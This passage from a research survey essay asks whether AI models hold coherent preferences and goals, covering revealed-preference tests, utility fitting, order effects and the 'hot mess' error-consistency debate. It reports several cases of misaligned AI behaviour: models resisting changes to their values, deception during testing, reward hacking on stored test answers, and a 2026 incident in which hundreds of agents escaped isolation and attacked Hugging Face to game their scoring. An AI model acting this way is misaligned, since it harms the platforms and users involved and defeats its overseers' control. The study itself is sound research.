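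By 2020 Ngo had come to think that the core disagreement was about how much we can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the systems we have to worry about. This is a better question than whether intelligence is like momentum, because someone can accept every theorem about AIXI and still doubt that it describes next year's models. Genewein and colleagues hold roughly this position. They regard the endpoint as well understood, but treat the obstacles on each of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence (more computing power, new kinds of AI, large groups of agents, and AI that improves itself) as open research questions.

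## Whether smarter people and AI models choose more consistently

Researchers can test the prediction about capable AI without settling what an ideally intelligent agent would be like. They can check whether more able people, or larger AI models, choose more consistently. Larger language models mostly rank options more consistently than smaller ones. They are much less reliable at judging how much better one option is than another, and some of their rankings change when the order of the options is swapped.

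### Finding inconsistency in choices alone

A shopper's purchases can show that no utility function describes her, even if nobody knows what she likes. Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2 on Monday, the prices swap on Tuesday, and she spends $10 each day. She buys two apples and four pears on Monday, then four apples and two pears on Tuesday. Each basket would have cost only $8 on the other day, so each day she turned down the other day's basket plus $2 worth of extra fruit. If she always prefers more fruit to less, each basket must be worth more to her than the other, which is impossible.

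The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions. A purchase reveals that the buyer likes her basket at least as much as every other basket she could have afforded, and economists can link these comparisons into chains. GARP requires that if the comparisons rank basket X at least as high as basket Y, directly or through a chain, then X was not cheaper than Y when she bought Y. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function that increases with the quantity of each good fits all of them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using theorems of this kind to test and train AI models, because the tests don't need correct answers to compare the models' choices with.

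GARP is a pass-or-fail test. Economists measure how serious the violations are with Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. They work out what the shopper could have afforded if every budget were smaller by the same fraction, and increase that fraction until the contradictions disappear. With $8 a day instead of $10, she could have afforded the baskets she turned down but no extra fruit, so her index is 0.8. A consistent shopper scores 1. If Monday's basket had cost $9.50 on Tuesday, her index would be 0.95, because the contradiction needs both comparisons and cutting the budgets by slightly more than 5% would remove one of them.

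A high score doesn't require good judgement. Someone who buys only apples, whatever they cost, scores 1. GARP also doesn't test the Independence axiom, so a person can pass it and still not maximise expected utility.

### Ability and consistency in people

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that many well-known biases are almost unrelated to cognitive ability. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), they compared university students' answers to reasoning problems with their scores on the SAT, an American college admission test. Students with high scores were about as likely as the others to be swayed by a problem's wording, to keep spending on something because they had already put money into it, and to show the preference for certainty that Allais described. High scorers did better on some other problems, such as judging whether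 an argument is valid when its conclusion is hard to believe.

Stanovich and West's explanation is that ability helps only if people notice there is a mistake to avoid. In most of the framing experiments, each student saw only one version of the problem, so nothing alerted them that they might answer the other version differently.

Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues found a stronger connection in *Understanding the Relationship Between Rationality and Intelligence* (2023). They gave more than 300 people several tests of rationality and several of intelligence, then used a latent-variable model, which estimates what a group of tests has in common and so removes much of the error in any single test. The correlation between rationality and general intelligence was about 0.5, meaning differences in one account for about a quarter of the variation in the other. Some of the rationality tests did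 not share the common factor, so the result depends partly on which tests researchers include.

Neither study used GARP. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, applied it to 1,182 Dutch adults, who each made 25 choices about how to divide points between two accounts at varying exchange rates. A computer then picked one round and one account at random and paid 25 euro cents for each point in it. Younger, better-educated and higher-income people were more consistent. Among people mainly responsible for their household's finances, being one standard deviation more consistent was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, after controlling for income, education, occupation and family structure.

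Choi and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a general ability to make decisions, although the experiment can't show that being consistent made anyone richer. They also note that people may be consistent because they follow a simple rule in a complicated situation, in which case their choices may not reveal what they prefer.

By the same measure, GPT-3.5, the language model behind the first version of ChatGPT, was more consistent than people. Andrews reports that in 2023 Chen and colleagues gave it budgets to divide, and its average index was above 0.997 in each of four areas: risk, time, food and sharing with others. GPT-3.5 was much less capable than an educated adult at most things, so a high score on this test is a poor sign of general intelligence. The tasks involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so the model had few chances to contradict itself.

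### Five hundred outcomes

The best-known evidence that models become more coherent as they become more capable comes from *Utility Engineering*, which Mazeika and colleagues published in February 2025. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, including GPT-4o. They showed the model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used a program to select the comparisons likely to be most informative.

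The team fitted the answers with a random-utility model, which assumes that an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next around a fixed average. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve is below z. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 1, 0 and −1, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula predicts that the AI will choose the first over the second 84% of the time, the second over the third 84% of the time, and the first over the third 98% of the time. If one set of averages and variances predicts the answers well, the AI has something close to a single ranking.

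The fit improved steadily with the AI models' scores on MMLU, an exam-style test that covers many subjects. Preference cycles became much rarer, occurring in less than 1% of sets of three outcomes for the largest models, compared with the quarter that coin flips would produce. Larger models also gave firmer answers, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a sign of growing completeness. Better comprehension may explain part of the trend, since a model that often misreads questions will give inconsistent answers whatever it prefers.

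The team also tested whether the fitted utilities behave as decision theory requires. In larger models, the utility fitted to a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, was closer to the gamble's expected utility. This held even when the question didn't state the probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of each Democratic candidate winning, weighted by their chances. The team could predict the utilities from the models' internal activity with a simple linear formula, and did so more accurately for larger models. This suggests that the models represent something like utility internally, though information can be present in a network without affecting its choices.

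The team then asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities therefore help predict answers in a different format, but they still miss many. A model's stated choice may also differ from what it would do as an agent.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to GPT-4o's choices between different numbers of lives, and calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to changes to their own values, but also more opposed to gaining power by coercion.

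### Order effects and averaging

A model that has to answer A or B will produce data that look like preferences even if it has none. Its answer may depend on the wording or on which option comes first. To check this, Mazeika and colleagues repeated the questions for GPT-4o and a smaller version in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings and labels, and in the middle of long software engineering tasks. The resulting utilities were highly correlated across these variations.

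Order effects were rarer in larger models but did not disappear. The team argues that models express indifference this way. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered A whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000. The team therefore averaged the two orders, so that always answering A counted as a 50–50 preference, which made the fitted utilities much more accurate.

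The example shows that GPT-4o's answers depend on the options when one is clearly better, but it doesn't show exact indifference. If GPT-4o also answered A in both orders at $3,500 and $4,000, it would have a preferential gap between the car and the money, because improving one option would not break the tie. Averaging forced choices across both orders can't distinguish a gap from indifference at a single price, but testing a series of closely spaced prices could.

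Averaging can also create a ranking where there wasn't one. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short stories and asked which described the morally worse act. Each story violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or physical care for others. The seven principles make 21 pairs. The team used six sets of stories, from the most severe violations to the least, and presented each set in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. They read each model's probabilities for the two possible answers instead of sampling repeatedly.

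In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable answers fitted a single ranking of the principles. That is far more than chance, since 21 coin flips would produce a consistent ranking of seven items about once in 400 sets. But the preferences were often weak. Only 8 sets still fitted a single ranking when the researchers required a probability of at least 90% for every choice, and 6 of those 8 were from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked harm to people's physical wellbeing as worst in one order and second least bad in the other.

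When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking. These rankings were nearly the same and resembled typical human judgments, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For the three of these models that the paper examines most closely on this point, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set.

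This weakens the case for reading order effects as a sign of indifference, at least for moral questions, because an indifferent model would not keep revealing new rankings as the order changed. It does not directly overturn Mazeika and colleagues' results, because they averaged over two orders of the same pair, while Wasson and colleagues also averaged over different stories. A model might reasonably change its ranking from one story to another, for example by ranking a severe betrayal above a minor injury.

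### Rankings and amounts

A ranking gives ordinal information, the order of the options, but expected utility also requires cardinal information, how much better one option is than another. Models do noticeably worse on tests that require cardinal information.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested 12 models on choices between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. All 12 favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk every time, and they rarely showed cyclic preferences. When both options were the same portfolio, nine of the 12 almost always chose the same letter. This habit is harmless because the options are identical, and it supports the view that order matters most when the options are similarly good.

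The models did much worse on a test called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both others should not change the odds of choosing the first over the second. This condition differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's Independence axiom, which concerns gambles. The score for each comparison is 2 / (1 + r), where r is the factor by which the odds change. If the odds go from 3:1 to 9:1, r is 3 and the score is 0.5, even though the first portfolio is still more likely to be chosen.

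| Smaller and larger model | Transitivity score | Irrelevant-alternatives score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 8B and 14B | 0.957 and 0.983 | 0.644 and 0.322 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 0.994 and 1.000 | 0.920 and 0.763 |
| GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o | 1.000 and 1.000 | 0.586 and 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.857 and 1.000 | 0.498 and 0.503 |

In these pairs, the larger model never has a lower transitivity score, but in three of the four it does worse on irrelevant alternatives. That doesn't necessarily make it less rational, because the irrelevant-alternatives test partly penalises strong preferences. A model that chose at random would get a perfect score, since its odds would always be even. Of the 12 models, Llama 3.1 8B has the highest score on this test and its choices depend least on the portfolios' returns and risks, while Gemma 4 31B has the lowest score and its choices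 depend on them most.

Buchanan and Foster also trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow a utility function with one of two levels of risk aversion. The copies' choices on new portfolios closely matched their target levels. But the more risk-averse copy scored lower than the original model on transitivity (0.958) and irrelevant alternatives (0.800), so the training did not make it more coherent in every respect.

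Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested amounts more directly. They described a user's tastes in a prompt and asked models two kinds of question. One asked for the most the user would pay for an item, such as a hotel room. The other gave two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $200 for room X and $260 for room Y, and the rooms cost $150 and $180. X would leave the user $50 better off and Y $80 better off, so Y's price would have to rise by $30 to make the user indifferent. If the model answers $10 instead, its answers are inconsistent about how much better Y is, although both kinds of answer favour Y.

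Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, answered 300 questions 15 times each, so the team could separate lasting contradictions from random variation. The questions formed nine groups, each with its own user and type of item. For five of the models, no utility function fitted any of the nine groups. The sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, failed this test in only four groups, but it had the largest errors for hotels. Its answers probably varied more, which makes a contradiction harder to prove.

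After fitting the best possible utilities, the typical remaining error was about 2–6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19–45% for hotels. Depending on the model, the two kinds of question gave clearly different amounts in 42–88% of comparisons. But they clearly favoured opposite options in only 2–13%, so the rankings were much more consistent than the amounts.

These answers are a model's judgments about someone else, so they show little about any preferences of its own. Ford and colleagues also did not ask people the same questions, and people give conflicting answers about what they would pay too. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about GPT-4o's exchange rate between American and Japanese lives, because that figure is an amount, and asking for it in another way might give a very different one.

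### One noisy ranking or several

Revealed-preference theory assumes that a single agent makes all the choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that applying the theory to language models requires replacing budgets with prompts and purchases with generated text. It is an open question whether a model's answers to separate prompts come from anything like a single agent.

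In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that language models often choose inconsistently. They gave seven open models pairs from four lists of 50 items and asked which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city had more people, or which isotope had the longer half-life. They asked each question in four wordings and with the pair in both orders. Suppose a model has a single ranking, with the same kind of random error on every item. If it chooses X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time, it should choose X over Z at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain in nearly every combination of model and task, even when the wording and order stayed the same. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive,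 the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

This is only partly a challenge to Mazeika and colleagues' method, though Chawla and colleagues present it as one. The method lets random error differ in size between outcomes, so a single ranking can break the rule. Suppose X and Y have average utilities of 2 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, while Z has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. X beats Y 99% of the time but beats Z only 84% of the time, because Z's utility is sometimes very high. But uneven error can't explain a true cycle such as the one with the athlete, because the outcome with the higher average should always win more than half the time.

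The alternative explanation is that each answer follows one of several rankings. Each ranking is consistent, but together they can produce a cycle, as the votes of a company board can. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted new answers better. For the runaway car, DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers required the equivalent of nearly five rankings, while Gemma 4 31B's required only one. Gemma 4's answers about jokes required about three. Several rankings can't be the whole explanation, because the method selected a single ranking in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task.

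Inconsistency also appeared in the questions about cities and isotopes, which have correct answers. A model that hasn't learned two cities' populations may rely on different clues in different comparisons, such as how famous a city is or which state it is in. Learning more facts would make its answers more consistent without giving it more coherent values.

The moral test gives less support to the idea of several rankings. Wasson and colleagues found that only 13 of their 60 sets of choices fitted any mixture of consistent rankings. But their criterion is strict. If a model always chooses X over Y and Y over Z, every ranking in the mixture must put X above Z, so even a small chance of choosing Z over X counts as a failure. Chawla and colleagues compared only how well statistical models predict, and a mixture can predict better than the alternatives and still fail an exact test.

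### Reasoning before answering

Buchanan and Foster, and Wasson and colleagues, studied models that answered immediately, but many current models can write out a chain of reasoning first. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways of answering on all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and found that models satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned first.

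To test Completeness, the researchers asked each question in both orders and counted a failure if the model's choice changed or it said it couldn't compare the options. For Transitivity, they used sets of three options, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that costs one, or staying silent. For Continuity, the model chose between a certain $20 and a gamble between $30 and $10, while the chance of $30 rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. A consistent model should switch only once, from the $20 to the gamble. The Independence test checked whether mixing two gambles with the same third one changed the model's preference between them.

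The last two tests are less informative because the example prompts told the model to maximise its monetary gain. A model that follows this instruction and does the arithmetic correctly will satisfy both axioms, whatever it would prefer without the instruction. Reasoning may have improved the results partly by improving the model's arithmetic.

In separate tests without that instruction, models that reasoned still tended to choose the option with the higher expected payoff. One small model, Qwen3-4B, switched sharply from certain sums to gambles once the gamble was worth more on average, and it treated a stated probability of 30% as 30%, which people often fail to do. In one transcript, when choosing between $20 and $30, it reasoned that an AI can't receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

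Prompts easily changed these choices. When told to act as if it felt even mild fear, Qwen3-4B never gambled, however good the odds. The same kind of instruction lowered its scores on the axioms only modestly. A prompt can change a reasoning model's attitude to risk while leaving its choices largely consistent. The consistency may therefore come more from how well the model pursues whatever aim the prompt suggests than from a utility function that persists across conversations.

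## Whether AI systems act on consistent goals

A model that ranks outcomes consistently when asked may still do nothing to bring about the ones it ranks highest. People who care about an outcome usually work harder for it, so researchers have tested whether language models do the same. They have also examined models' mistakes, because a system that pursues the wrong goal should err in the same direction each time, while one with no stable goal should err differently on each attempt.

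### Working for a preferred outcome

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first fitted utilities to the choices seven models made between outcomes, using the same statistical method as Mazeika and colleagues. The models included GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were either policies or numbers of lives saved, such as saving 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people from a particular country. On average, the fitted rankings predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting.

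They then offered the outcomes as prizes. Each model wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model wrote two entries from prompts that were identical except for the outcome. One prompt used an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking, and the other used one from the bottom third. Three language models, which were not told what the sponsor had promised, judged which entry was better.

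Over 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, not counting ties. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the result is indistinguishable from chance. No model did reliably better on any of the four tasks when it was writing for an outcome it preferred. Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| Difference between the two prompts | Entry counted | Win rate |
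|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | High-ranked | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try harder, or none | With the instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or none | Harmful | 40.5% |

These comparisons rule out several mundane explanations for the null result. The judges could recognise better work, and the models could produce it. Telling the models to try harder made their incident reports about 66 words longer on average, while promising a preferred outcome added fewer than two words. The models had also noticed the sponsor's promise, since they wrote worse when it was harmful, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. Neither larger gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before writing their essays made a difference. The models wrote no better for the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives than for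 a competition with no stated prize.

Both prompts in the test of effort promised money for a children's hospital, but the models wrote better when told to try harder, so they had not been doing their best for a good cause without that instruction. This counts against the objection that an agent for which effort is no burden would do its best for any outcome it considered an improvement, and so would write equally well for a large prize and a small one.

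In this experiment, a utility function explained the models' choices between descriptions but did not help predict how well they wrote. Under the rational-agent model, one utility function should explain all of an agent's choices, including how hard to work. The result therefore makes it harder to interpret the fitted utilities as goals.

This is still only a null result on four writing tasks, and the confidence interval does not rule out a small effect. The models may have doubted that a sponsor would save a thousand lives because of an essay. Training may also have taught them to write equally well whatever the stakes, as most users would want, and a preference could still affect how well they do on tasks where training has no such effect. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models, because of the cost, and they accept that other settings or future models might give different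 results.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that models' seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. This is reasonable if the worry is that a model secretly works towards the outcomes it ranks highly, but less reassuring if someone asks the model for advice. They cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. A charity that asks a model to divide a relief budget between countries should therefore worry about how it values lives in each, even if the model wouldn't write a better essay to save the people it favours.

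### The hot mess hypothesis

Many arguments about AI risk assume that a very intelligent machine would pursue its goals more consistently than people do. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the opposite with his "hot mess theory of intelligence", which says that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. He used "coherent" more loosely than decision theorists do, to mean roughly that a single goal explains an entity's behaviour.

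His evidence was a small survey. Four volunteers listed 60 entities: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, with instructions to consider how well one fixed utility function could explain the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". None of the participants knew the hypothesis. In every category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

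The survey measured opinions, and the participants disagreed widely about coherence, though they mostly agreed about intelligence. The question also makes simple things seem more coherent. An ant does so little that one goal can explain most of its behaviour, while a person might pursue a career and raise children. Having many goals isn't a failure by the person's own standards unless they act in ways that undermine those goals.

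Less coherent entities can also be more effective, as Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged. Suppose a company grows from ten employees to a thousand, and the share of their work that serves a common purpose falls from 90% to 30%. The company is now much less coherent, but the work that serves the common purpose has risen from the equivalent of nine employees to three hundred.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

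Sohl-Dickstein later joined a team that tried to replace these opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used a standard statistical distinction between two kinds of error. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high has bias. One that is right on average but gives a different reading each time has variance. For squared errors,

error = bias² + variance.

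The team gave a model the same task many times, usually 30, to see how much of its error was the same on every attempt. They defined error-incoherence as

error-incoherence = Σ variance(q) / Σ error(q),

where each sum covers all the questions q in a test. The result is a number from 0 to 1. At 0, the model makes the same mistakes every time. At 1, all its error comes from inconsistency between attempts.

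Because this is a ratio, it can rise when a model improves. Suppose two coding models each attempt a task with ten automated tests, many times over. For a test that a model passes with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). Averaging over the ten tests gives:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests it always passes | 5 | 8 |
| Tests it always fails | 3 | 0 |
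| Tests it passes half the time | 2 | 2 |
| Squared bias | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Variance | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Error-incoherence | 12.5% | 50% |

The newer model makes a quarter as many errors as the older one and is no more erratic, but its error-incoherence is four times as high because it no longer makes the consistent mistakes. On a single test, error-incoherence is p(1 − p) divided by 1 − p, which equals p, the model's pass rate. A rise in error-incoherence therefore doesn't mean that a model has become less reliable.

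Hägele and colleagues tested several frontier models of summer 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They also tried to fix real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark and answered questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. For multiple-choice questions, the team used a version of the split designed for probabilities, and other versions gave similar results.

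For the safety questions that had no answer options, the team converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how widely the answers were spread. This shows how much a model's answers vary, but not how far they are from a correct one.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The clearest finding was that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. When the team sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, its errors were less consistent on the questions that took longer. In one of the most extreme cases, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

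Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check, the team split the attempts at each question by whether their reasoning was longer or shorter than the median. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their error-incoherence was much higher. The same was true on SWE-bench when the team split attempts by the number of actions.

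*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that the correlation between longer attempts and more varied answers could come from the questions. A short argument may support only one or two of the four options, while a long one can make any of them look plausible. Long attempts would then produce more varied answers whichever model was reasoning. This explanation leaves the correlation intact but weakens the case that something about the models makes them lose track of their aim.

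Giving a model a larger reasoning budget had a different effect from letting it reason longer on its own. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The team suggests that larger budgets help models detect and correct their mistakes. The reduction was much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between naturally long and short attempts.

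The effect of model size on error-incoherence varied with question difficulty. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every difficulty, and on easy MMLU questions their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size because variance fell more slowly than bias, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 showed a similar split, except that Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

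The team also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that repeatedly adjusts its position to find the lowest point of a function. The function was

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

where x is a position in four dimensions, b is the lowest point and A determines the shape of the slopes around it. This is like walking to the bottom of a valley that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. The models learned from 20,000 recorded walks by a real optimiser, and then took 2,048 steps by themselves from new starting points. The largest had about a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. The team concludes that they learned the right objective faster than they learned to keep moving towards it reliably.

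The demonstration is clean but provides little evidence about misaligned goals. Every recorded walk led towards the same lowest point, so the models had no other goal to learn. If a small model consistently stopped in the wrong place, it probably did so because it could not calculate the steps well enough.

Finally, the team tested ensembling, which means combining several answers to the same question. They averaged the probabilities from up to 32 of o4-mini's attempts at each GPQA question. As expected from theory, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts, while the bias stayed the same. Suppose a model's squared bias and variance are both 0.10, so its error-incoherence is 50%. Averaging four attempts reduces the variance to 0.025 and the error-incoherence to 0.025 / 0.125, or 20%. Ensembling is easy with exam questions, but it can't reverse an action an agent has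 already taken, such as deleting a customer's files.

### What the ratio leaves out

Hägele and colleagues argue that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI consistently pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, RobertM (2026) objects that the ratio doesn't account for how much harm the consistent part of the error does. He imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Its error-incoherence is almost 100%, but he sees no reason to conclude that it won't pursue goals contrary to his interests.

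Suppose a bookkeeping program handles 10,000 payments. It gets 200 of them right only 90% of the time and the rest right every time. Its error-incoherence is 90%. If it also sent one of the other payments, worth $5 million, to the wrong account every time, its error-incoherence would fall only to 86%, because the ratio treats every payment equally.

Low bias is still somewhat reassuring, because a harmful plan that takes many sessions is harder to carry out if the AI aims at something different in each one. But how reassuring it is depends on the absolute size of the bias in the situations that matter, which a ratio averaged over a whole test doesn't measure.

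RobertM also points out that a rock, or a broken model that gives the same answer to every question, is perfectly coherent by this definition, so a low incoherence score is not a sign of intelligence or of having a goal. The objection is weaker against using the measure to compare capable models, since those are the systems whose behaviour people are trying to forecast.

His complaint about deception is more serious. The paper associates misalignment with consistent, undesired outcomes, but an AI that was hiding its aims would behave well during testing. If it later acted on those aims, the ratio would count this as bias. Until then, a test with 30 good answers out of 30 would show no error of either kind, so the measure can't distinguish a trustworthy model from one that is hiding its aims.

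RobertM also disputes the claims about size. He argues that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models'. For Gemma 3, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. In its revised summary, the team fairly describes the relationship between model intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent". The results don't support a general rule that smarter models make less consistent errors, but they also give no reason to expect size alone to make errors consistent.

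Part of the dispute was about the word "coherence". One of the paper's authors replied to RobertM that using it for the measure had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The measure does not show how often a model makes mistakes, or whether its mistakes within a single attempt all push in the same direction. It also does not test whether a model satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, since a model could satisfy them all and still make random errors because its information was poor.

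Others objected that future models are unlikely to be incoherent, because AI companies are working hard to keep models on course through longer tasks. That work is compatible with the paper's findings, because companies are trying to reduce total error. Total error can fall while the inconsistent share of the remaining error rises, as happened with the two coding models.

Hägele and colleagues give two reasons to expect AI systems to act inconsistently. The first is theoretical: a language model moves from one state to the next, and only a tiny fraction of all systems that do this steadily optimise a fixed goal. RobertM answers with a reply written by Claude Opus 4.5, which points out that systems that produce grammatical English are also a tiny fraction. Developers do not pick systems at random, and training has already produced models that write fluent English. The second, stronger reason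 is that small errors accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them.

The team acknowledges in the paper that it can't say much about open-ended goals or hidden objectives, because bias and variance are well defined only when there is a known target, such as a correct answer or a set of tests to pass. The team also did not investigate what causes the rise in error-incoherence.

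Hägele and colleagues add that bias has two possible sources. A model may consistently depart from its training objective, or that objective may differ from what its developers intended. They believe their own tasks had little of the second problem. But a company might train a coding agent on tests that a program can pass by storing the expected answers. As the agent becomes more capable, it may store them more reliably. Its error on the tests would then fall to zero, while its error relative to what the company wanted would become almost entirely bias. For this reason, they consider reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important than the risk that a model develops an unrelated goal of its own.

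### Irrational reasoning and misaligned values

An AI can also have the right aim and fail to achieve it. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, define "rational value risk" as the expected utility of the best answers a model could give, minus the expected utility of the answers it does give. In principle, this distinguishes a model with the wrong values from one that reasons badly about the right ones.

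They measured the gap at successive stages of training for Tülu 3, an open model. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the gap on a set of competition mathematics problems was 0.72 after training on example answers. Training on preferences between answers reduced it to 0.36, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers reduced it to 0.34. Taking a majority vote among many answers also narrowed the gap, as one would expect if part of the error is random.

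The measurement is cruder than the definition. For mathematics and code, Qian and He give a correct answer a utility of 1 and a wrong answer 0, and assume that an ideally rational model would always be correct. The gap is therefore the error rate, and a model that never learned the necessary theorem gets the same score as one that knows it but reasons carelessly. In conversational tasks, they use a larger model's answers in place of ideal ones, so the gap partly measures the difference in ability between the two models. The distinction is useful, but these experiments do not show how much of a model's failure is due to irrationality.

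### An attack by hundreds of agents

AI agents seemed to behave much more coherently in a July 2026 incident. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the incident for the evaluation organisation METR and Redwood Research, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an automated program scored their work.

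By Hägele and colleagues' standard, hundreds of agents departing from their instructions in the same direction is bias, not variance. The incident also fits their warning about badly specified goals, because the agents pursued a score in ways their developers did not intend. Agents whose individual errors are erratic may still be able to sustain a common project if they can share what they learn.

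The agents' apparent aim was narrow and came from the evaluation they were taking. They could have pursued it for days without a complete ranking of outcomes or any goal that would outlast the evaluation. But Wijk and colleagues also found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which is hard to explain if each agent wanted only a high score for itself.

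## Rational choice as a basis for alignment theory

The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued something their developers had not intended. To prevent such failures, developers need an account of what an AI should pursue, and alignment researchers have mostly used the rational-agent model to give one. They have used it to state what a reliable machine would have to do, to describe the people the machine serves and, more recently, to propose a training signal. An objection to one of these uses often does not apply to the others.

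### Understanding the ideal agent first

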